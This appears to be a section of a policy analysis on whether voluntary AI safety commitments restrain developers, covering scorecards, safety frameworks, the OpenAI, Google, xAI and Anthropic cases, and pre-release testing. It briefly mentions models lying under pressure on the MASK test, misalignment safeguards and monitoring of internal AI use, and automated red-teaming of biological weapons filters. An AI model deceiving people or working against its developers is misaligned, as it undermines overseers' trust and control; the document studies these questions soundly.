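These studies can't simply be repeated for AI, mainly because there are so few developers. Simmons and Hopkins had more than 40 matched countries, and their interval for the year after signing was still 39 points wide. Because uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, ten matched pairs of AI developers would give an interval of about 80 points, too wide to distinguish a powerful rule from a useless one. Even ten pairs would be hard to find, because the leading American developers all signed at Seoul. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same difficulty in other concentrated industries, where nearly every company tends to adopt such a program at once.

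Even a study with more AI companies would lack an outcome measure. Chemical companies were reporting their emissions before Responsible Care began, so researchers could compare each company's performance before and after it joined. No comparable data measure how much risk each AI developer created before and after it signed a pledge. California has required developers to report serious safety incidents only since January 2026, long after the leading companies signed their pledges. Serious accidents are also too rare to serve as the main measure. King and Lenox relied on unusually detailed public reporting to study the chemical industry, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

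Their explanation for the failure of Responsible Care may apply to AI governance better than their methods do. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies regulate one another. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and government regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission then ordered a shutdown.

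This is a single case without a comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the chemical studies. AI also has few companies, and a small group can watch its members closely and notice cheating. But AI developers compete fiercely and have no equivalent of the institute's inspectors. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know what its members are doing. California's attorney general is independent and can seek penalties when a developer breaks its own framework, but may need a whistleblower to find out.

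## Scorecards of kept commitments and what they measure

Several outside groups monitor AI developers, but unlike nuclear inspectors, they can't inspect the developers' sites. They give each company a percentage, grade or count based mostly on what it publishes. These scores may not show how far overlapping governance arrangements have restrained developers.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has security practices for its weights, whether it has a program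 to detect insider threats, and whether it limits which employees can access the weights.

The team scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, which required 480 decisions. A company got a point if the team found something it had published by the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76 percent, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Two people handing out points at random, but at the team's overall rate, would agree about half the time, so 76 percent is less agreement than it sounds. The team traces much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, which also makes it hard to say whether companies kept them.

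OpenAI scored highest with 25 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (76.7 percent) and Microsoft (73.3 percent). Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent. The average is 53.3 percent in the published paper's results section, but 52, 53 or 54 percent in the abstracts of different versions.

Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each. (The results section gives an average of 22.9 percent, but this must be a mistake. If eleven companies score zero and nobody gets more than two points out of three, the average can't be higher than 20.8 percent.)

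The eleven companies that scored zero do not necessarily leave their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories barely develop models. Others may have good security that they prefer not to describe, because a description could help an attacker. The companies promised to protect their weights, but only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliges them to publish what they do.

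### Doing it and proving it

To earn a point, a company has to do what it promised and also publish proof. Its score is therefore roughly the share of its promises that it carries out, multiplied by the share of those for which it publishes good enough proof. A company that carries out 90 percent of its promises but documents only half of those gets 45 percent, the same score as a far less careful company that carries out half of its promises and documents 90 percent of those.

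A score can also overstate how well a company keeps its commitments. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

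The weighting is also a problem, because each indicator counts for one thirtieth of the total, however much of a burden it puts on the company. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have strong commercial reasons to advertise. All 16 also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Eight companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking such content, which gave each of them four points, the same as Apple's total score.

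Supporting research, education and public understanding is worth three points, the same as securing model weights. If weight security counted for half of the total, OpenAI's score would fall from 83 percent to 76, and Meta's from 67 to 37. Neither way of scoring is obviously correct, but someone who wants to know whether promises restrain companies should care most about those that are burdensome to keep. On those, the scores are low or the evidence is missing.

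### Grades from seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgment. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, published the latest edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Seven outside reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged the grades into a score, on a scale where 4.3 is an A+.

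| Company | Grade | Score | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

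Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between the winter 2025 edition and this one, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02. If three reviewers had each raised one of its grades by a single step, it would have kept its C+.

The fall of xAI from a D to an F is harder to interpret. For the first time since the index began, the company didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey, so the reviewers had less to go on. The institute's staff acknowledge that they struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that they have to assume companies' official reports are true. But the reviewers also cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale. The index measures more than disclosure because it includes incidents like this and models' results on safety tests, but both fall under current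 harms, which makes up only a sixth of the overall score.

The reviewers were most troubled to find that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels. Some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do. This finding is firmer than most of the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts. A weaker promise is also easier to keep, so a company's score against its current policy can improve while the company becomes less cautious. A fair scorecard therefore needs a fixed standard, such as the 2023 wording that Wang and colleagues used or the reviewers' own view of what safety requires.

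The reviewers' standard is open to dispute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing cover steps that a careful company could reasonably decline to take: endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and answering the institute's own survey.

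The institute's views may affect the order of the companies less than they affect the grades. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the top three places in the White House study. This is only modest reassurance, because both groups of scorers read many of the same kinds of company documents and would reward companies for publishing them.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open-source developers. It releases its model weights, so its customers can decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. The complaint is fair for some indicators. One scores companies on whether they stop users from disabling safeguards by retraining the model, but it is very hard to stop users who have the weights. Still, a company that releases its weights can publish a safety framework, and Mistral promised in Seoul to do so.

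### Counting frameworks

That promise can also serve as a scorecard on its own. METR's December 2025 count, which found twelve frameworks from twenty signatories, is still the latest full one. The Future of Life Institute covered seven of the twenty in its 2026 index and reported no new frameworks, with Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still having none published.

METR's total counts every framework equally, whether it is thin or thorough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

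A company's score depends as much on the standard as on the company. Anthropic gets 80 percent when scorers compare it with the White House commitments, a C+ when reviewers apply their own standards, and 34 percent when the comparison is with mature high-risk industries. These scores don't contradict each other because each uses a different standard.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that a company's documents may not reflect its practice. They also found that many commitments give outsiders little to check. Companies often write that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". A company can hardly break such a promise, so a scorecard of broken promises will miss it.

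No one yet knows how well the frameworks reduce risk, either. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, also counted at least twelve companies with frameworks. But it noted that many frameworks don't explicitly connect a model's capabilities to their effects in the world, and that companies often leave their risk thresholds implicit instead of basing them on measurable evidence of harm. There is also too little systematic data on harm from AI to check whether companies with fuller frameworks cause less of it.

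The number of published frameworks is also becoming a poorer test of whether developers are keeping the Seoul pledge. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks, so a new one may be due more to the law than to the pledge. The Future of Life Institute reports that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This timing is some evidence that the laws affected what companies wrote.

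### How much of the 83 percent the commitments caused

Even a perfect measure of a developer's conduct would not show whether the commitments changed it. OpenAI earned 25 points out of 30. In the formula for effectiveness, 25 is *a*, the observed result, and 30 can stand for *c*, the best achievable result. We don't know *b*, the points OpenAI would have earned if it had never signed. The table shows how much the effectiveness score depends on *b*.

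| Points without the commitments (*b*) | Points the commitments added | Effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 25 | 0.83 |

An 83 percent score is consistent with every row. The commitments could even have changed Apple more than OpenAI. This would be true if, without them, Apple would have earned none of its four points and OpenAI would still have earned all 25 of its points.

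Wang and colleagues scored companies only once, so their data have no baseline. The automated search that supplemented their reading covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. A company could therefore earn a point for a practice it adopted that spring, before it had made the promise. The researchers recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the companies did anything they wouldn't have done otherwise.

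The differences between companies suggest some screening. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the September signatories 44.6 percent. The July group had two more months to act, but both groups had over 15 months, and the researchers suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for everyone else. The forum may have helped its members comply, or the companies that joined may already have been more careful. Membership was also the main way to earn one of the 30 points, which slightly exaggerates the gap.

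A few of the points have a known baseline. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The institute didn't exist when the companies made their commitments in July 2023, so this conduct must have been new. But they may have given access more because the institute asked for it than because of their earlier promise.

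All 16 companies in the White House study were signatories, so it offers no comparison with companies that stayed out. The Future of Life Institute's index includes two companies that didn't sign at Seoul, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and their average score is 0.67, compared with 1.45 for the seven signatories. But both nonsignatories are Chinese, and both made a similar pledge at home. Alibaba is better compared with Z.ai, a Chinese company that did sign, and their scores are nearly identical, at 0.87 and 0.88. One pair is too few to settle the question, but it gives no sign that signing mattered. Signatures don't predict the rest of the ranking well either. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice and came last, while Meta refused to sign the code and came fourth.

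Researchers could partly fix this. Wang and colleagues have released their search scripts and the sources they collected, so another team could apply the same 30 indicators to what companies had published by July 20, 2023, the day before the first signing. It could also score xAI and Mistral, which never signed the White House commitments. If scores rose much more among signatories than among other companies, that would support the defenders of the patchwork. But the scores would still measure only disclosure, and signatories have an extra reason to disclose because they want to show that they kept their word.

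### Whether being graded changes anything

A scorecard might also restrain developers directly. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that more than half of the companies took part this time, compared with little or no interest at first.

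Five of the nine companies did answer the survey. But Tegmark has a stake in the index, answering commits a company to very little, and an internal discussion can end with no change. The evidence would be stronger if companies fixed the weaknesses reviewers had marked down before they fixed similar ungraded ones, and if employees cited the grade as a reason in internal messages.

Companies may also respond to a scorecard by improving only their documents. On its website, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". For several companies, these include publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy.

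The evidence that scorecards help campaigners is somewhat better. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen of an index that rates technology companies' respect for users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements information they could use. Such pressure has limits. In February 2026, more than a year after the institute published the first edition of its index, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it still received the highest grade in the institute's 2026 edition.

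## Commitments that became costly to keep

A developer that keeps an easy promise shows little restraint, because it would probably have done the same without the promise. Its behaviour is more informative when keeping the promise would delay a product or help a rival. In those cases, sceptics of overlapping arrangements expect the developer to find a way out, while defenders expect at least some developers to keep their promises anyway.

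Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone is 30 percent confident that a promise constrains a developer. If the promise is easy to keep, the developer might be 95 percent likely to keep it when constrained by it and 90 percent likely otherwise. Seeing the developer keep it then raises confidence only to 31 percent. Now suppose keeping the promise means holding back a finished model for three weeks. The developer might be 60 percent likely to wait if the promise constrains it and 10 percent likely if it doesn't. Confidence then rises to 72 percent if the developer waits and falls to 16 percent if it goes ahead.

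A developer in this position can keep the promise, reinterpret it, ignore it or rewrite it. There are possible examples of all four since 2025, but they are not a fair sample, because watchdogs look for breaches and have nothing to report when a company quietly waits until a safeguard is ready.

### A safeguard OpenAI said it had not promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. If a model rates High for cybersecurity, the requirements include safeguards against misalignment, in case the model works against its developers' intentions. OpenAI must have these in place for "large-scale internal deployment", or widespread use inside the company.

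On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both its own framework and California's SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards the framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work through a long series of actions without human direction.

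The two sides agree on more than this suggests. OpenAI says in its safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had been monitoring internal use for five months. But the monitoring doesn't happen in real time, so it can't prevent harm, and OpenAI concedes that it would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The two sides therefore mainly disagree about whether the framework required more.

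The framework lists misalignment safeguards as a requirement at the High level without mentioning autonomy. The condition OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, appears in the same table's next column, which describes the risks. OpenAI can point out that the safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", so each safeguard might apply only when the matching risk is present. A second table, on long-range autonomy, calls for a misalignment report if a model rates High in any category. This could apply to every such model or only to those that are also autonomous.

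The critics' reading is more natural. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and according to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed. An outside summary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also lists misalignment safeguards as something a High cybersecurity rating triggers, but adds "probably", so at least one careful reader had some doubt long before a release depended on the answer.

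Even under its own interpretation, OpenAI needed good grounds to believe that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It admits it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and expert judgment. The evidence in its system card is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated cyberattacks, and government testers at CAISI found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage test by the security company Irregular.

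OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that capability. It couldn't firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, but it assumed the model lacked that capability. This meant it didn't need safeguards that it hadn't finished.

The system card shows that someone at OpenAI had compared the framework with the company's practice by the day of the release. The framework led OpenAI to explain the gap in writing but did not stop the launch. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions, which would make the text match what it had done. That July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

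### Exceptions claimed by Google and xAI

Google faced a similar complaint about a February 2026 release. In its Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, the company promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

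Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, recounts that the group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that for seven days the public was using a frontier model whose evaluations Google had not published.

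The inference is plausible, but the test scores don't prove it. The comparison is between a special reasoning mode and an ordinary model, and letting a model reason for longer can raise its score considerably. As Gallagher quotes it, the promise also requires Google to evaluate but not to publish. If Google ran its further evaluations before the launch and they covered the right risks, it may have kept its promise without giving outsiders a way to check. But Google's first answer is weak even if Deep Think did run on the older model, because the promise applies to any large gain in performance, whatever the cause.

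xAI's promise was much easier to check. In August 2025 the company published a framework with a numerical limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1 that scored 71.9 percent. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

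Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. Either the framework had an exception for coding models, which made its limit narrower than it looked, or xAI broke a promise it had made only a week earlier.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but must mean dishonesty, since the article describes it as just below the limit.) A score so close to the limit could mean that xAI kept training the model until it passed, in which case the promise changed the model. It could also be a coincidence. Scores from earlier versions of the model would help to show which, especially if xAI held back one that had failed.

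### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier scaling policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, although people dispute how firm this commitment was. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. METR's original proposal for such policies also suggested letting a developer continue if its rivals did, as long as it told its employees, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. But one critic who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

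Just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate and thinner document it uses to satisfy the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the separation on the grounds that the scaling policy concerns the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence, while the laws define catastrophic risk by their own thresholds. SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This difference explains why Anthropic might want two documents, but not why the legal one, on Gallagher's account, commits the company to so little.

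The separation protects Anthropic if it falls short of its scaling policy. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law because it treated OpenAI's main safety framework as legally binding, but a similar lapse from Anthropic's scaling policy might not violate SB 53. But Anthropic probably could have dropped the pause without a separate document. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law lets a company change its safety plan as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

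Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its scaling policy. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

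Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. The policy's reasoning is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

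Kaplan could be right about what would make the world safer, and his argument would still support the sceptics. A unilateral promise to pause is most valuable when rivals are not being careful, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation. The company also says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while rivals raced ahead without strong protections, which means it withdrew the promise before it had to pause.

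Karnofsky explains why Anthropic didn't wait. People generally understood the old policy to require the company to protect its models against state-backed hackers once they reached the next capability levels. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

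Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would do the public much good, because the evidence of danger would probably be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. This created the pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. One would expect some pressure of this kind if people inside Anthropic took the promise seriously, since they would have no reason to worry about test results if they all planned to ignore it. But the promise didn't create as much urgency about safeguards as the previous level had. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

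Karnofsky thinks waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because other developers would have learned that they could scrap commitments once keeping them became inconvenient. Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical of the change, but he also would rather a company abandon a promise openly than break it silently later.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance structure, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 guaranteed the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas the previous version had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. It also clarified that progress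 that was steady or slowing overall would not meet the threshold for automated AI research, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

Anthropic nevertheless announced on November 10, 2026, that it had met that threshold, which applies when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. The old policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and according to Karnofsky, crossing it would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down.

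The new policy instead calls for logging and monitoring all critical AI development, ambitious security research, systematic checks on the models' alignment, and better internal attacks on the company's safeguards. Anthropic had already finished some of this work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on October 6, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching this goal when it set it, so the goal was more than a formality. But the company's plan for this threshold doesn't require it to hold back a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing for a share sale as a statement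 that it will not slow down unilaterally.

The November announcement gives some support to another of Karnofsky's predictions, that honesty about risk would be easier if it did not carry an excessive penalty. Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, though in a report dated one day earlier it had judged that its newest model had not met it. But Anthropic made the announcement in an amended securities filing, and a company selling shares has separate legal reasons to disclose such things.

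### Safeguards that Anthropic did pay for

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required, called ASL-3. This is the best-documented case of a developer keeping a promise when doing so was a real burden. The safeguards included filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky credits the policy for the strength of those filters.

Karnofsky also describes the work the filters created. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them working as those products changed. The filters sometimes blocked harmless requests, so other staff had to deal with annoyed customers and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The account is specific enough to be credible, but it gives no figure for lost sales or extra computing and does not describe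 any model that Anthropic delayed because of the safeguards.

The security half of ASL-3 is a more doubtful example. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological and chemical danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past its filters, and that few employees could steal a model.

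Anthropic had also put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes its models harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks it probably met the narrower standard even without these limits. The company did work that the final wording may not have required, but it also lowered the standard just when it had to meet it.

Anthropic had done something similar on a smaller scale in 2024. It admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. The company said this would prevent rushed testing, which is reasonable, but the longer interval also made the same delay less likely to count as a breach.

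### Whether anyone has enforced the promises

The complaint against OpenAI could have become the first test of SB 53. In February 2026 a representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing in or after late March, still concluded that nobody was making the companies follow their own rules. Neither Nolan nor Gallagher reports any action under the EU's code of practice.

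New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it could not have applied to any of these releases. xAI released its coding model before SB 53 took effect. The lack of a public case against OpenAI in the first weeks is only weak evidence that SB 53 has no force, because investigations take time and are often confidential.

If the attorney general accepted that ambiguous wording excuses a developer, other developers would have a reason to write ambiguously. Rejecting the excuse would give them a reason to write clearly, but also to promise less.

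### What each outcome implies about restraint

A promise can influence a developer long before it becomes burdensome to keep. A company may build a safeguard because it expects to need it, then decide at the last minute that it doesn't. Breaking or dropping the promise therefore doesn't prove that it never had an effect.

| Outcome | Most likely example | Before the promise became costly | Afterward |
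|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Anthropic's filters | Teams gave the work priority because of the promise | The promise restrains for as long as the company would otherwise loosen the safeguard |
| Reinterpreted | OpenAI's misalignment safeguards | The promise may have encouraged early work on monitoring | Only the narrower reading can restrain |
| Ignored | xAI's limit on dishonesty | Little sign of any effect | No restraint, unless the company later returns to the promise |
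| Rewritten | Anthropic's commitment to pause | The promise put pressure on staff and on risk assessments | Only the new text can restrain |

Reinterpretation is the hardest outcome to judge, because a company's stated intention may be genuine. If OpenAI always meant to require the safeguards only for autonomous models, it never promised them for GPT-5.3-Codex, and its failure to finish them is not evidence of weak restraint. Plans or messages from 2025 could show what its staff thought the framework required. If staff were preparing the safeguards for any model with a High cybersecurity rating, OpenAI's later reading narrowed its original commitment.

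The timing of a change also matters. Anthropic dropped its pause more than eight months before it declared the threshold met, which gave outsiders time to object and rivals and lawmakers time to respond. OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report for the model it affected, so outsiders couldn't contest it before the release. Anthropic's approach was more open, but in both cases the developer was free to continue when its commitment became hard to keep. The same is true where companies have weakened their pause commitments, which reviewers for the July 2026 safety index found at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Axios.

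Anthropic kept one promise and rewrote another from the same policy. The filters were expensive, but Anthropic could build them and keep releasing models. The pause would have let competitors overtake it. Karnofsky concludes that promises work best when their goals are ambitious but achievable, and the ASL-3 filters fit that description. None of these cases shows a developer keeping a promise that meant falling behind its rivals.

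## Access to models before release as an indicator

When outsiders test a model before release, both they and the developer know it happened, so access is easier to verify than most safety promises. Access can also restrain a developer more directly than a published document can. Testers may find a flaw that the developer has to fix or explain, and waiting for the tests takes time that a rival could use.

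Developers have their own reasons to welcome testers, who bring scarce expertise and reassure customers. Government testers may also know classified facts about weapons and cyberattacks that no company can look up. A developer might therefore give them access without having pledged to, so a test alone is weaker evidence of restraint than the terms of access.

### A scale for grading access

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
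|---|---|---|---|
| Which version do testers get? | An older model, or none | A late version that the developer is still changing | The version it will release, with and without its safeguards |
| How long before release? | No time | A few days | Long enough to test, repair and test again |
| How deep is the access? | What a customer gets | Extras such as weaker safeguards or a view of the model's reasoning | Internal data and interviews with staff as well |
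| May testers publish? | No | Yes, after the developer removes what it wants | Yes, except for details that would help an attacker |
| Can a bad result stop the release? | The developer need not respond | The developer must explain in writing why it is going ahead | Somebody outside the company can block it |

The model version testers get, the time they have and the depth of their access determine what they can find, while whether they may publish and whether anyone can stop the release determine what happens next. Adding up the points would hide this difference. Testers with full marks on everything except the power to stop a release would score eight out of ten, even if the developer ignored them. A regulator with the power to block a release might never find a reason to use it if it saw only what customers see.

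A high grade shows only that access could restrain a developer. To judge whether it did, an observer has to ask what access the developer would have given anyway. Terms that a developer would normally resist, such as letting testers publish unfavorable results, are better evidence of restraint than another routine test.

### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

At the end of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. Nobody published the agreement's text, but the government said in a press release that both sides had recognized their role in testing and would collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The number of companies is also unclear, since one news report at the time counted eight, but the later complaint about missing access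 concerned four.

Sunak's words suggest that the companies had agreed to hand over their new models. The chair's summary of the testing session supports a weaker reading, in which they accepted that testing was important and left the details for later. When reporters asked in April 2024 why three of the four had not yet given AISI access, the companies did not deny that an agreement existed. This slightly favors Sunak's account, though a company may have other reasons not to contradict a prime minister. Neither account specifies a date, model version or depth of access, so while the companies may have violated the spirit of the agreement, nobody can point to a published term they broke.

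The same news report said the companies would "deepen" the access they already gave to the taskforce that became AISI. Sunak had announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. Crediting the summit with all the later testing would therefore overstate its effect on these three companies.

### The testing agreements and how many models they covered

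The American agreements were more definite. On August 29, 2024, the US institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. These tests rate fairly well on publication but zero on power over release, because neither institute could block a release.

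AISI said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models since its founding. In May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, the American body said it had done more than 40 evaluations. These figures show that testing has become routine, but not how many tests took place before release, how long they lasted or what developers did with the results. They also don't show which body has done more testing, because AISI counted models and CAISI counted evaluations.

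The American body, now called CAISI, also has a small budget, which ABC News puts at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports.

The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is harder to grade. The order allows the government up to 30 days of access, which could be long enough to test and repair a model, but it sets no minimum. The administration has kept the framework's finished text secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September, so outsiders can't tell which version of a model testers receive or whether the developer has to respond to a bad result.

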